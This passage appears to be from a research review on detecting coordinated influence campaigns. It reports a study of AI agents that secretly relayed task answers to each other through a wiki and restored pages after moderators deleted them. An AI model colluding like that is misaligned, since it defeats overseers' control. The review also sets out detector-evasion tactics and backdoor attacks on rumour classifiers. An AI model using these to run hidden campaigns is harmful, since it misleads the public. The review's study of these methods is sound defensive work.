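In one test, Pacheco and colleagues used tweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation that disinformation campaigns targeted during the Syrian civil war. They compared the retweets of 11,669 accounts, excluding those with fewer than ten retweets, and kept the strongest 0.5% of links between accounts. Two of the resulting clusters were a group that retweeted attacks on the White Helmets and a group that retweeted messages supporting them. The method needs no labelled examples, but it can't identify which of these groups, if either, is deceptive. The researchers recommend that a person inspect every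 cluster.

### Behaviours that need no text

A program can detect co-resharing and shared timing without analyzing the content of posts, because it needs only the identity of the reshared post or the time of posting. Pacheco and colleagues looked for people promoting cryptocurrencies by comparing the half-hour periods in which accounts had tweeted. They found clusters that appeared to be inflating prices, but also many that were posting spam or advertisements. Account records can also help reveal coordination, as in one case where 23 Twitter accounts used the same handle within five days.

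Comparing hashtags, wording or images means reading the content. Pacheco and colleagues foresaw in 2020 that operators would use language models to paraphrase their messages. They suggested matching sequences of hashtags instead of wording, since a campaign aimed at one audience would probably keep the same hashtags. They also class shared links as content, though links are a borderline case. A program can compare two web addresses without understanding either, but an address is part of the post and often contains a headline.

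| Behaviour | What the program compares | Content-agnostic? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Co-resharing | Identity of the reshared posts | Yes |
| Timing | Times of posts | Yes |
| Handle changes | Account records | Yes |
| Shared links | Web addresses | No, though only just |
| Shared hashtags, wording or images | The posts themselves | No |

### Why obscure posts count for more

Half the country may reshare a prime minister's resignation, so two accounts that both did so have little in common. The usual remedy is to give each post a weight that falls as more accounts share it. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, use

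weight = ln(1 + N/n)

where N is the number of accounts in the data and n is the number that shared the post. They multiply this weight by the number of times an account shared the post, which gives a profile with one number per post. The similarity of two profiles x and y is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = Σ xⱼyⱼ / √(Σ xⱼ² × Σ yⱼ²)

Suppose there are 10,000 accounts. A famous post that 5,000 of them reshared has a weight of 1.10, a middling post that 100 reshared has a weight of 4.62, and an obscure post that five reshared has a weight of 7.60. Eva and Finn reshared the same three famous posts, and Gita and Hugo reshared the same three obscure ones. Each of the four also reshared three middling posts that their partner did not.

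| | Eva and Finn | Gita and Hugo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the three posts in common | 3 × 1.10² = 3.6 | 3 × 7.60² = 173.3 |
| From each person's other three posts | 3 × 4.62² = 64 | 3 × 4.62² = 64 |
| Similarity | 3.6 / 67.6 = 0.05 | 173.3 / 237.3 = 0.73 |

Without the weights, both pairs would score 0.5.

The weighting has two weaknesses. Two people who have reshared only the same three famous posts get a perfect score of 1, because the cosine doesn't measure how much evidence there is, so researchers leave out accounts with little activity. A big campaign also lowers the weight of the posts it reshares. If 1,000 campaign accounts reshare a post that nobody else has reshared, its weight is only 2.40.

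### Coordinated accounts in the 2019 UK election

*Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues, 2020) is based on 11.3 million tweets that 1.2 million users posted in the month before the vote. It applies this kind of weighted similarity to the retweets of the 10,782 users who retweeted most.

In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2025) used the same tweets to find where coordinated accounts sit in a cascade. They kept the top 1% of similarity links and labeled the accounts those links connected as coordinated. They then selected the 49,331 tweets that were written by non-coordinated accounts and retweeted by at least one coordinated account. Of the 205,277 accounts that retweeted them, 1,192 were coordinated.

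The team reconstructed the trees by attaching each retweeter to whichever of the accounts they followed had shared the tweet most recently. The results were:

| Average | Coordinated accounts | Other accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps from the root | 1.26 | 1.56 |
| Minutes after the original tweet | 259 | 354 |
| Users who retweeted from the account | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Coordinated accounts sat nearer the root and acted about an hour and a half sooner. The evidence that they drew in more users is weak. When the team resampled the data, the average of 0.61 had a standard deviation of 0.12, larger than the gap of 0.08. The team reports the gap as statistically significant, but its test compared 50,000 resampled averages from each group, and with that many, almost any gap would test as significant.

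Cinelli and colleagues also counted the links in each cascade that joined a coordinated account to an ordinary one. The share of these mixed links rose with the share of coordinated accounts, then levelled off when both shares reached about 50%. They conclude that using a few well-targeted accounts is an effective tactic, and that a campaign gains nothing by adding more once coordinated accounts make up half of the cascade.

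But we would expect a similar pattern if the accounts had no tactics and links formed at random. If a share x of accounts are coordinated, random linking makes the share of mixed links 2x(1 − x). That gives 18% when a tenth of the accounts are coordinated and 50% when half are. The curve that Cinelli and colleagues fitted gives about 15% and 46%. When more than half of the accounts are coordinated, random linking would make the share fall again, while the fitted curve stays flat. The way they chose the tweets could explain this difference. The original author is never coordinated, so every coordinated account that retweets the author directly adds a mixed link.

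### Did the labels produce the result?

The study defines coordination by retweeting and then measures how coordinated accounts retweet, so some of its findings may be circular. The weighting favours little-known tweets, so accounts count as coordinated largely because they retweeted the same ones. Such tweets have small cascades, in which no account can be far from the root. Cinelli and colleagues did find coordinated accounts mainly in small cascades.

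This could account for the whole difference in position. Suppose that both kinds of account average 1.2 steps from the root in small cascades and 1.6 steps in large ones. If 85% of coordinated accounts' retweets and 10% of everyone else's are in small cascades, the overall averages are 1.26 and 1.56, as in the table. Matching cascades by size, as Juul and Ugander did for true and false stories, would show how much of the difference remains when cascade size is the same.

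The difference in speed is less circular, because the labels didn't use the times of retweets, but it may still reflect how active the accounts were. Cinelli and colleagues write that every account they compared was among the top 1% of retweeters, but 1% of 1.2 million users is about 12,000 and they count 205,277 retweeters. The comparison group therefore seems to be mostly ordinary users, who probably check Twitter less often and so retweet later.

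Keeping the top 1% of links also guarantees that some accounts will count as coordinated, even if everyone acted alone. A fairer test would label accounts from their behaviour in the first two weeks and measure their speed and position in the last two. It would also compare them with equally active users in cascades of the same size.

### How much influence they had

Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, reanalyzed the UK cascades to measure the influence of coordinated accounts. They counted the ordinary accounts that retweeted directly from a coordinated one, then divided this by the highest count that the same number of coordinated accounts could have reached from the best positions in the tree.

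In Keith Urbahn's nine-node tree, for example, the best position for a single coordinated account is the root, since six accounts reshared from Urbahn. If the coordinated account were @JakeSherman, from whom only @ByronTau reshared, the score would be 1/6, or 17%.

Di Marco and colleagues applied this to 4,116 cascades of at least 15 accounts. Some small cascades scored high, but the larger ones typically scored around 10%, and the team concludes that the coordinated accounts were generally inefficient. However, these cascades exclude tweets written by coordinated accounts, so a coordinated account could never be the root, which is usually the best position. In Urbahn's tree, nobody but Urbahn could score above 17%, and in a star cascade, every resharer would score zero. The low scores therefore result partly from how Cinelli and colleagues chose the tweets.

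The results were different for accounts that Twitter had linked to state-backed operations. Di Marco and colleagues built networks of who had retweeted whom and simulated a message spreading from each operation's accounts, with a 30% chance of passing along each link. For most of the Iranian operations, and for those from Ecuador and Cuba, the message reached more people than when it started from an equal number of accounts in the network's best-connected core. For the Russian, Chinese and Thai operations, it generally reached fewer.

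These simulations measure how well placed the accounts were, not how many people a real message reached. The networks also come from data that researchers collected around each operation, which makes its accounts look more central than they were on Twitter as a whole. In the United Arab Emirates network, 37% of the accounts belonged to the operation. The UK labels show only that accounts behaved alike, as Di Marco and colleagues warn, while Twitter's labels identify accounts that it judged inauthentic. The difference between the two results may reflect the data more than the operators' skill.

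### Combining timing with wording

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, combine one measure of timing with three of text. They scored six Telegram channels and nine Reddit communities on their coverage of events such as the war in Ukraine. The timing measure is burstiness:

B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

Here μ is the average gap between a channel's posts and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. A channel that posts exactly every hour scores −1, one that posts at random times scores about 0, and one that posts in bursts between long silences scores closer to 1. The text measures are the range of a channel's vocabulary, the phrases it shares with other channels, and how similar its posts are in meaning.

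IntelSlava, a pro-Russian Telegram channel, had the highest combined score in four of the six periods studied. Rybar, another pro-Russian channel, came last among the Telegram channels in all six, although its posts were usually the most alike in meaning. Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute Rybar's low scores to its language. It writes in Russian, so it shares almost no phrases with the English channels, and the many word endings in Russian make its vocabulary look richer. They take this as evidence that no single signal is enough. But the combined score would probably miss a campaign that published one script in two languages.

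Only the measure of common phrases compares channels with each other. The other three describe each channel on its own, so a channel with an excitable editor and a small vocabulary could score fairly high without coordinating with any other. Antonakaki and Ioannidis had no labels to check their ranking against. In the two main periods, posts in r/CredibleDefense, a Reddit community for military analysis, were more alike in meaning than those of the Telegram channels, because its members use the same specialist terms.

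### Fans, activists and newsrooms

The main objection to all these methods is that people who care about the same things often act alike. In the UK data, Nizzoli and colleagues found that the most coordinated groups were small ones made up of activists and political antagonists, not supporters of the main parties. One group campaigned for women born in the 1950s who had lost out when the state pension age changed. Another opposed a tax called the loan charge. How coordinated an account was had almost nothing to do with how likely it was to be a bot. Among the pension campaigners, Twitter had suspended fewer of the highly coordinated accounts than of the rest, which fits a genuine grassroots movement.

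The largest cluster that Pacheco and colleagues found on one day before the 2018 US midterms had 404 accounts, all posting through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president whenever someone died from gun violence. Their posting was certainly coordinated and automated, but the users had presumably signed up because they wanted stricter gun laws.

News can make unconnected accounts look coordinated. Share buttons on news sites give thousands of strangers the same wording. During the Ukraine period, the six Telegram channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis studied all posted within the same six-hour window 21.5% of the time, although some were pro-Russian and others pro-Ukrainian. They were covering the same war and kept similar hours.

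*On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) found that a classifier trained to recognise state operations mistook the coordinated activity of legitimate communities for state activity. It also raised false alarms when users reacted to real-world events. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) notes that sincere activists can become "unwitting agents" of a state operation. A single cluster may therefore contain both paid operators and sincere activists, in which case no single label is correct for the whole group.

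### How much similarity chance would produce

Coincidence is the easier part of the objection to answer, because it can be tested with a null model, a simulation in which accounts keep some of their ordinary habits but otherwise act independently. If the simulation often produces as much similarity as the real data, coordination isn't needed to explain that similarity. Pacheco and colleagues left this test to future work, and Silva and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier paper, have since run it.

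Their null model starts from a list of every time an account used an item, such as a hashtag. Shuffling the items while leaving the accounts in place changes who used what, but not how active each account is or how popular each item is. In practice, they approximate this shuffle by random sampling. To get the p-value for a pair of accounts, they simulate 100,000 pairs with the same activity levels and calculate the share that are at least as similar as the real pair.

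Accounts that use hashtags more often tend to look more similar by chance. Typical chance similarity is about 0.2 for accounts that used hashtags ten times and above 0.9 for those that used them 500 times. In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74, so a fixed cut-off would treat them alike. But chance would rarely produce such a close match for the less active pair (p < 0.01) and would usually produce an even closer one for the more active pair (p > 0.9).

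A low p-value for one pair is still weak evidence when there are so many pairs. Fewer than 1% of about 800,000 linked pairs had a p-value below 0.01, and chance alone could produce about that many. Silva and colleagues therefore combine the evidence by multiplying a pair's p-values for retweets, hashtags and links, and then multiplying the results for all of an account's partners.

Across nine state operations, the resulting scores had an average AUC of about 0.75. They separated a Venezuelan operation's accounts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but for one Iranian operation the AUC was 0.34, worse than guessing. These figures cover only accounts active enough to compare, which were about half of the operations' accounts and under 4% of the ordinary ones. An operator can therefore avoid the test by keeping each account's activity low.

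Everything depends on which habits the null model preserves. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* compares four null models for timing:

| What the null model preserves | What it therefore treats as innocent |
| --- | --- |
| The period that the data cover | Very little |
| Each account's first and last activity | Being active in the same weeks |
| Each account's active dates and daily rhythm | Being online at the same hours |
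| The times at which people shared each item | Reacting to the same news |

For most of the seven behaviours the study examined, the choice of null model changed whether an operation was judged detectable. A null model that preserves too little will flag harmless groups such as football fans. Preserving too much may cause the model to miss a campaign, because it treats a surge in sharing an item as normal even when campaign accounts caused most of it. The study's search methods also returned some significantly dense clusters that did not match the known operation. The study cites Pantè and colleagues (2025), in which earlier evidence that different states had coordinated with each other disappeared once ordinary accounts were added for comparison.

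Small groups are much harder to detect than large ones. The simplest test in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* adds up the evidence from every pair of accounts. In a population of 10,000 accounts, it can barely detect a group of 200 whose pairs have a typical p-value of 0.26, compared with 0.37 for independent accounts. A group of 100 would need a typical p-value of 0.09, and a group of 50 would need 0.001. Checking every possible group could reveal weaker signals but would take far too long. Combining evidence from four independent behaviours of equal strength halves the signal needed from each.

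Null models can't resolve the rest of the objection, because the pension campaigners really were acting together and a good null model should flag them. Whether a group is deceiving anyone depends on who runs the accounts and whether they admit it, a separate question that Malkamäki and colleagues ask about disclosure.

### A test with only one possible result

A badly built null model can be worse than none, because it can give a false finding a convincing p-value. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes making this mistake with data from a small German wiki. Investigators had reported in September 2026 that thousands of AI agents, which described themselves as OpenAI models, were using the wiki as a message board to pass each other answers to research tasks. Murtuza wanted to know whether different agents edited the same pages around the same time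 more often than expected by chance.

The first attempt collected pairs of edits that two different agents had made to the same page close together in time. It then shuffled the agents' names and counted how many pairs still involved two different agents. In the real data, all 2,286,667 pairs did, and the p-value was 0.0005, the lowest possible with 2,000 shuffles.

To see what went wrong, suppose a page has four edits, two by agent A and one each by agents B and C. The four edits form six pairs, five of which involve different agents. Murtuza's program discarded the sixth pair before the test, so the real data scored five out of five. Shuffling the names is equally likely to put the two As on any of the six pairs. Five times out of six they land on a pair the program kept, and the score drops to four. Shuffling can never raise the score, so the real data will look remarkable whatever the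 agents did.

Murtuza then collected the pairs without looking at the names, and the result reversed. Of 27,162 pairs of edits within 24 hours of each other, 88.6% involved different agents, significantly fewer than expected by chance. The main pattern was single agents making several edits in a row to pages they were already working on.

Even this figure depended on leaving out eight pages that almost every visitor edits, such as the wiki's front page. Including them raised the number of pairs to 556,513 and the share involving different agents to 95%. Viral posts and popular hashtags can similarly fill a coordination network with links between accounts that aren't coordinating.

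The agents were nevertheless working together. Murtuza found that 4,320 edits, nearly a third of the total, contained messages of the kind they used to relay information, and that 53 agents had restored pages after a moderator deleted them. The corrected test missed this because it measured the average pair of edits, and most pairs had nothing to do with the relay. A coordination network built by averaging over everything accounts do could miss a campaign for the same reason, if the accounts post mostly about football and only occasionally push the campaign's message.

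## Experiments with planted campaigns and deliberate evasion

Researchers can seldom check whether a detector of coordinated accounts is right, because platforms rarely reveal which accounts belonged to a campaign. Twitter did so for some state-backed operations, but its lists contained only accounts it had already caught, so a detector that does well on them may just look for the same clues Twitter used. Running a fake campaign on a live platform would be a better test, because researchers would know which accounts belonged to it, but as Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *BotSim*, ethical rules strictly limit such experiments.

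Researchers plant their own campaigns, either in a recording of real posts or on a simulated platform with AI-run users, so that they know exactly which accounts belong to the campaign and can count which ones a detector catches or misses. Other researchers have deliberately tried to fool propagation classifiers. The results are unfavorable for detectors that rely on shared timing, links or copied text, and they provide surprisingly little evidence about the shape of cascades.

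### Twenty campaigns on Telegram

For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels posted between March and August 2025. A Telegram channel is a feed that its owner writes and subscribers read, and a post spreads when other channels forward it. About a fifth of the messages concerned the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Iran and Israel. Without posting anything to Telegram, the researchers added fictional channels to two-week stretches of this record and ran detectors on the combined data.

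Most of the planted campaigns had ten channels. A language model imitated a different real channel for each one and wrote ten ordinary posts a day about real headlines, as cover. It also wrote posts that pushed an invented claim, such as a rumour that a new humanitarian corridor would open. The 20 designs varied in several ways:

- The channels posted identical text, separate paraphrases, a mixture of English and Russian versions, or restatements in each channel's own voice ("persona").
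- They posted within five minutes of each other or spread their posts over six hours.
- There were 5, 10 or 20 of them, with or without a shared link.
- Each channel posted the claim four times a day or once.
- The claim named an invented organisation or stayed vague.
- The background was a calm fortnight in July or the first two weeks of the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel.

Five detectors then scored every channel by comparing it with the others. They checked for identical text within an hour, the same link within an hour, posts in the same two-minute periods, similar words within six hours, and similar meaning within six hours. To compare meaning, the last detector converted each post into a list of numbers, using a model that gives an English post and its Russian translation similar lists.

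The table shows the AUC of each detector for eight of the designs, averaged over three versions of each campaign. Each campaign had ten channels. The last column gives the meaning detector's precision among the ten channels it ranked most suspicious.

| Campaign | Identical text | Shared link | Timing | Similar words | Similar meaning | Precision, top ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
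| Copied, within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, with a link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| English and Russian, over six hours | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Persona, over six hours, in wartime | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
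| Paraphrased, vague claim, once a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Persona, vague claim, once a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.03 |

An operator can defeat the detectors for identical text, shared links and timing at almost no cost, by rewording the posts, dropping the link and spreading the posts over an afternoon. (Some scores are below 0.5, probably because real channels occasionally post the same text as each other. The planted channels never do after paraphrasing, so they end up at the bottom of the ranking.)

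The meaning detector found every campaign that posted its claim four times a day, even when the campaign used two languages or ran during the war, because the posts still have to make the same claim no matter how they are worded.

The signal that survived depends on content, which is a problem for anyone hoping to find campaigns without reading posts. But Antonakaki and Ioannidis did not test every content-agnostic signal. None of their detectors used the shape of forwarding trees or looked for channels that forward the same posts. The recorded data could hardly have supported a test of shape, since real channels in a recording can't forward a post added later. The study also defines a cascade as the set of channels that forwarded the same post, so its cascades have a size but no depth.

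### Why quiet campaigns disappear

When each planted channel posted a vague claim in its own voice once a day, the meaning detector's precision among the top ten fell to 0.03. Across the three versions of the campaign, only one of the 30 top-ten places went to a planted channel. Picking channels at random would do about as well, since roughly 5% of them were planted. The AUC was still 0.87 because the detector ranked the planted channels above most real ones, but a few dozen real channels scored higher.

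The scoring formula makes this easier to understand. For each pair of channels, the detector calculates

w = c / √(n₁ × n₂)

where c is the number of matching pairs of posts and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of original posts from the two channels. A channel's score is the sum of its five highest values of w. The division is necessary because two busy news channels will publish many similar posts without any plan.

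Suppose that every version of a campaign's claim matches every other version and nothing else matches. With ten cover posts and four campaign posts a day, w is 4/14 and the score is 5 × 4/14 = 1.43. With one campaign post a day, the score is 5 × 1/11 = 0.45. Among real channels in the first week of July, the median score was 0.14 and the 90th percentile was 0.44. The campaign with four posts a day therefore scores far above nearly all real channels, while the one with a single post a day scores about the same as the most repetitive tenth, or about 20 channels in this data. The detector easily found campaigns with vague claims at four posts a day, so vague claims alone are not enough to hide a campaign.

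Watching for longer wouldn't raise the quiet campaign's score, since c and n grow together. It could help a method that measures how unlikely the matches are, such as the null model of Silva and colleagues, because 60 matches in two months are harder to explain by chance than seven in a week.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis gave the planted channels only two weeks of history, and the covers all drew on the same day's headlines. Real operators may use older accounts with more varied covers, which would probably make them harder to find, but they may also be careless, which would make them easier to find.

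### Whose channels get flagged by mistake

To catch 80% of the channels in the quiet persona campaign, the meaning detector had to flag 16.6% of the real channels. With up to 195 real channels, that is about 32 false alarms for every 8 planted channels caught, a precision of about 20%.

The rate of false alarms varied by type of channel. The detector flagged 30% of channels about alternative geopolitics, 29% of those that compile open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran. It flagged 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones, and no Israeli ones. Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute the pattern to channels that relay the same agencies or echo each other, so they publish similar posts without belonging to the planted campaign.

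No political group was always the most affected. During the war, the detector for similar words flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels (five of eight) and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. With so few Israeli channels, the exact rates mean little. But a platform that tuned either detector to catch quiet campaigns would burden some communities much more than others, and its choice of detector would determine which ones.

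### Restating a claim without resharing it

A recording can't show how other channels would react to a campaign, so Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated version of this part of Telegram. Twenty official and state-media channels supply the news through their real posts. A language model plays 100 other channels, using a description and sample posts from a real channel for each. In each posting session, the model receives up to 12 recent messages and can write new posts or forward some of those messages. The researchers base each channel's rate of posting and forwarding on its real habits, but the model chooses the content.

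In some runs, the researchers put each campaign channel into the feeds of five ordinary channels. During one simulated week of the paraphrase campaign, ordinary channels forwarded campaign posts only two to five times per run. But they also wrote their own posts restating the claim within a day of its appearance, 46 in one run and 31 in the other. In the persona campaign, they forwarded nothing and wrote 50 restatements in one run and 24 in the other. When no ordinary channel could see the campaign, none restated its claims.

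Restating a claim leaves no cascade. If 15 channels each put a rumour in their own words, the campaign has succeeded, but the platform records only separate original posts. An analyst would have to compare the posts' meanings to connect them.

It's less clear how often this happens on the real Telegram. The researchers set the simulated channels' forwarding rate to match real behaviour, so forwards made up only 7 or 8% of their messages. If the channels had treated campaign posts like any others, we'd expect about three or four forwards alongside 31 to 46 restatements, which is about what happened in the paraphrase campaign. The simulation therefore shows that forwarding leaves little trace on a platform where channels mostly write their own posts, but it doesn't show that channels prefer restating to forwarding when they come across a campaign.

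Restating a campaign's claim may also make innocent channels more likely to be flagged. In each paraphrase run, 15 ordinary channels restated the claim, and the meaning detector flagged 11 of them. But it flagged more than half of all ordinary channels in these runs, so we'd expect it to flag about 8 of the 15 even if restating had no effect. A channel that repeats a campaign's message will naturally look more like a member, but these numbers are weak evidence of how much more.

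### Why every detector failed inside the simulation

None of the five detectors could find the campaigns on the simulated platform. The meaning detector's AUC was about 0.6 at best, although it had found the same kind of paraphrase campaign perfectly among real channels. To catch 80% of the planted channels, it also had to flag 62 to 72 of the 120 ordinary ones.

Part of the reason is that the campaign channels wrote more cover posts in the simulation, 45.5 a day instead of 10. In the simplified calculation above, this lowers their score from 1.43 to 0.40, about the same as the quiet campaign's. That drop would hurt precision badly, but it wouldn't explain an AUC of 0.6.

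The larger problem was that the simulated ordinary channels matched each other too often. Their median score was 6.1, about 40 times the 0.14 of the real channels they imitated, and even the louder campaign's 1.43 would be far below that median. A typical simulated channel and its five closest partners had about 1.2 matching pairs for every post, which is possible because one post can match several others. The same model generated the posts for all 100 channels in response to the same news, so many of the posts were alike.

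The simulation did track the real daily volume of posts about the conflict closely (a correlation of 0.86), and activity rose when the war began although nobody had told the model about it. But it rose only 2.2-fold, compared with 10.6-fold in reality. Forwarding was also too concentrated. About 3.2% of simulated cascades reached four or more channels, against 1.1% of real ones, and the largest reached 12 channels, compared with 6 in the real data.

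Detectors' failure in this simulation is therefore poor evidence that they would fail on Telegram, and the tests on recorded data are more informative. The exaggerated cascades would also distort any experiment on tree shape, because a detector would compare the campaign with ordinary channels that don't forward as real ones do. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest that researchers routinely check how alike their simulated users are before testing detectors on them. They also point out that real platforms could come to resemble the simulation if many honest users start writing with the same few models.

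### An influence operation run by AI agents

In the Telegram experiments, the researchers scripted the campaign's timing and claims. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) left such choices to agents, programs that use a language model to decide what to do next. They simulated a platform like X with 50 agents, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Ten had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter accounts, half sympathetic to the candidate's side and half opposed.

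The ten campaign agents worked under three arrangements. In the first, they had only a common goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they met every five rounds to review results and agree on tactics. Each arrangement was run three times for 50 rounds. In the table, density is the share of possible links between campaign agents that their comments and reshares created, and similarity of reshares is the weighted cosine used to build coordination networks.

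| Measure | Common goal only | Known teammates | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reshares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Density | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | – |
| Similarity of posts in meaning | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity of reshares | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Average cascade size | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 | – |
| Average depth | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.57 | – |
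| Average maximum breadth | 2.71 | 3.08 | 3.24 | – |

Orlando and colleagues emphasise that agents that only knew who their teammates were coordinated almost as well as agents that planned together. Equally striking, agents that did not know their teammates still took 82% of their reshares from them, compared with about 18% if they had reshared from other accounts at random. Agents with the same goal and the same underlying model evidently tend to choose the same posts.

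The main text of the paper states that the agents received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but its appendix describes the prompt for agents with known teammates as adding explicit instructions for coordination. The increase from 82% to 96% may therefore be partly due to those instructions. The first column is better evidence of coordination that was "emergent" rather than instructed.

The similarity of reshares is the most useful row for detection, because a program can calculate it without reading any posts. Campaign agents scored about three times as high on it as ordinary ones. This suggests that campaigns run by AI agents could leave the same traces of co-resharing as those run by human teams. But the team did not run a detector, and the agents' task was to gain attention, not to avoid notice. An operator could tell them to reshare each other's posts less.

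The cascade figures can't show whether campaign posts spread in an unusual shape, because the study reports no cascades that ordinary agents started and didn't match cascades by size. The average depth of 0.53 means that at least 47% of the campaign's posts got no reshare or comment.

The statistical tests are also weaker than they look. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so three runs give 135 pairs to compare, but the results within a run aren't independent because the agents react to each other. Orlando and colleagues acknowledge that three runs of 50 agents are few and that another model might behave differently.

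The campaign agents in Orlando and colleagues' simulation were easy to tell apart from the ordinary ones, while those in Antonakaki and Ioannidis's Telegram simulation were almost impossible to find. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Orlando and colleagues gave their campaign agents a common task and their ordinary agents varied personal profiles, whereas Antonakaki and Ioannidis gave both groups the same kind of borrowed voice and the same news. How easy a campaign is to detect in a simulation can depend on how the agents are prompted at least as much as on the detector.

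### Simulated bots as test data

Qiao and colleagues used simulation to build test data for detectors that judge one account at a time. Their dataset, BotSim-24, combines real people's accounts with bots run by a language model. The team used earlier research on the clues detectors rely on to disguise the bots' profiles, writing and interaction patterns. Detectors that worked on older bot datasets did worse on this one.

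This is good evidence that training data goes out of date, but weaker evidence that AI-run bots are hard to detect in principle, because detectors have been improving. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), for example, combines an account's text with its behaviour and reports better results on BotSim-24 than earlier methods.

High scores on such data also need careful reading. *TRACE-Bot* had to discard bots from its training data to have equal numbers of bots and people, but it kept the original proportions in its test data, where bots outnumber people. On a real platform, most detectors would face the reverse, and their precision would be far lower.

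A second concern is that the human and bot accounts come from different sources, so a detector might learn to recognise simulated data without learning anything about deception. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) reduces this risk by training detectors on TwiBot-22, an existing benchmark, and testing them on four simulated botnets, including BotSim's. One of those botnets included no human accounts, so the researchers added 1,000 from elsewhere, and the concern remains for that part of the test.

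### Attacks on propagation classifiers

Anyone who can add to a post's cascade can try to change the label that a propagation classifier gives it. More recent attacks require less access than early ones, which, according to the 2024 study *Message Injection Attack on Rumor Detection*, assumed unrealistic powers such as editing other users' data or seeing the classifier's inner workings.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SINCon*, tested classifiers against an attack that adds machine-written replies to a rumour until the classifier labels it a non-rumour. Zeng, Peng and Li (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information*, used controlled accounts to share selected posts. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attack on Propagation-based Rumor Detectors*, tampered with the training data so that the classifier worked normally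 unless a conversation contained certain added posts, in which case it gave the label the attacker wanted. All three studies included Bi-GCN, the graph network that combines the words of posts along the reply tree.

| Study | What the attacker needs | Effect on Bi-GCN | Defence tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 50 replies per conversation, and a classifier to practise on | Accuracy fell from 90% to 76% on Twitter data and from 91% to 65% on Weibo data | Training that spreads influence more evenly over the posts |
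| Zeng and colleagues | 170 or 1,600 accounts with a history, and the classifier's verdicts | It misjudged 28% to 60% of the targeted posts | Retraining on examples of the attack |
| Jin and colleagues | False labels on some of the training data, and added posts equal to 20% of the conversation | It gave the attacker's label in 99% to 100% of cases | None |

Fifty replies are a substantial addition to most conversations, equal to about a fifth of the average tree in the Twitter benchmarks, though only 6% of the average Weibo tree. But an attacker does not need access to the platform's own classifier. When Zhang and colleagues prepared the replies using a different classifier, Bi-GCN's accuracy on Weibo fell further, to 56%.

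GACL, a classifier designed to resist such manipulation, had the worst result. Its accuracy on Weibo dropped from 92% to 49%. If that figure covers the whole test set, about half of which is rumours, GACL still classified ordinary posts well but missed nearly every rumour.

Zeng and colleagues' attack also depends on seeing the classifier's verdicts, since their software learned by trial and error which shares changed them. Keeping verdicts private would make this harder, though an attacker could still learn something from which posts the platform removes. The attack made classifiers accept fake news and reject real news, so a campaign could also use it to get an opponent's accurate story suppressed. It caused the five classifiers to misjudge 19% to 90% of targeted posts, depending on the classifier. Adding shares at random misled them in 5% to 36% of cases, so some were fragile even without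 a clever attacker.

The backdoor attack had the highest success rates, from 68% to 100% across five classifiers, and it is the hardest to notice. Accuracy on untouched conversations fell by less than 4 percentage points and occasionally rose, so a routine test would not reveal the attack. But the attacker needs much more control. Jin and colleagues altered and relabeled 5% of the training conversations outside the class they wanted the classifier to output, or about 25 conversations in Twitter16. An outsider can't easily change labels that a platform's staff assign. Data that researchers gather automatically from public posts may be more vulnerable.

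Jin and colleagues also worked with the numbers that represent a post's words inside the classifier, rather than writing actual posts. They leave producing sensible text to future work. Until someone does this, the near-perfect success rates describe what the classifier would do if such posts existed.

Two of their comparisons suggest that the content of the added posts mattered far more than their position in the tree. When they chose the positions carefully but took the content at random from the same conversation, the attack on a standard graph network worked less than 2% of the time. When they kept the designed content and chose the positions at random, it worked at least 95% of the time. We would expect this result if propagation classifiers are largely text classifiers. Even in Zeng and colleagues' study, where the attacker only added shares, the classifiers represented each account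 by the content of its past posts. None of the three studies attacked a classifier that uses the shape of the tree alone.

### Defences

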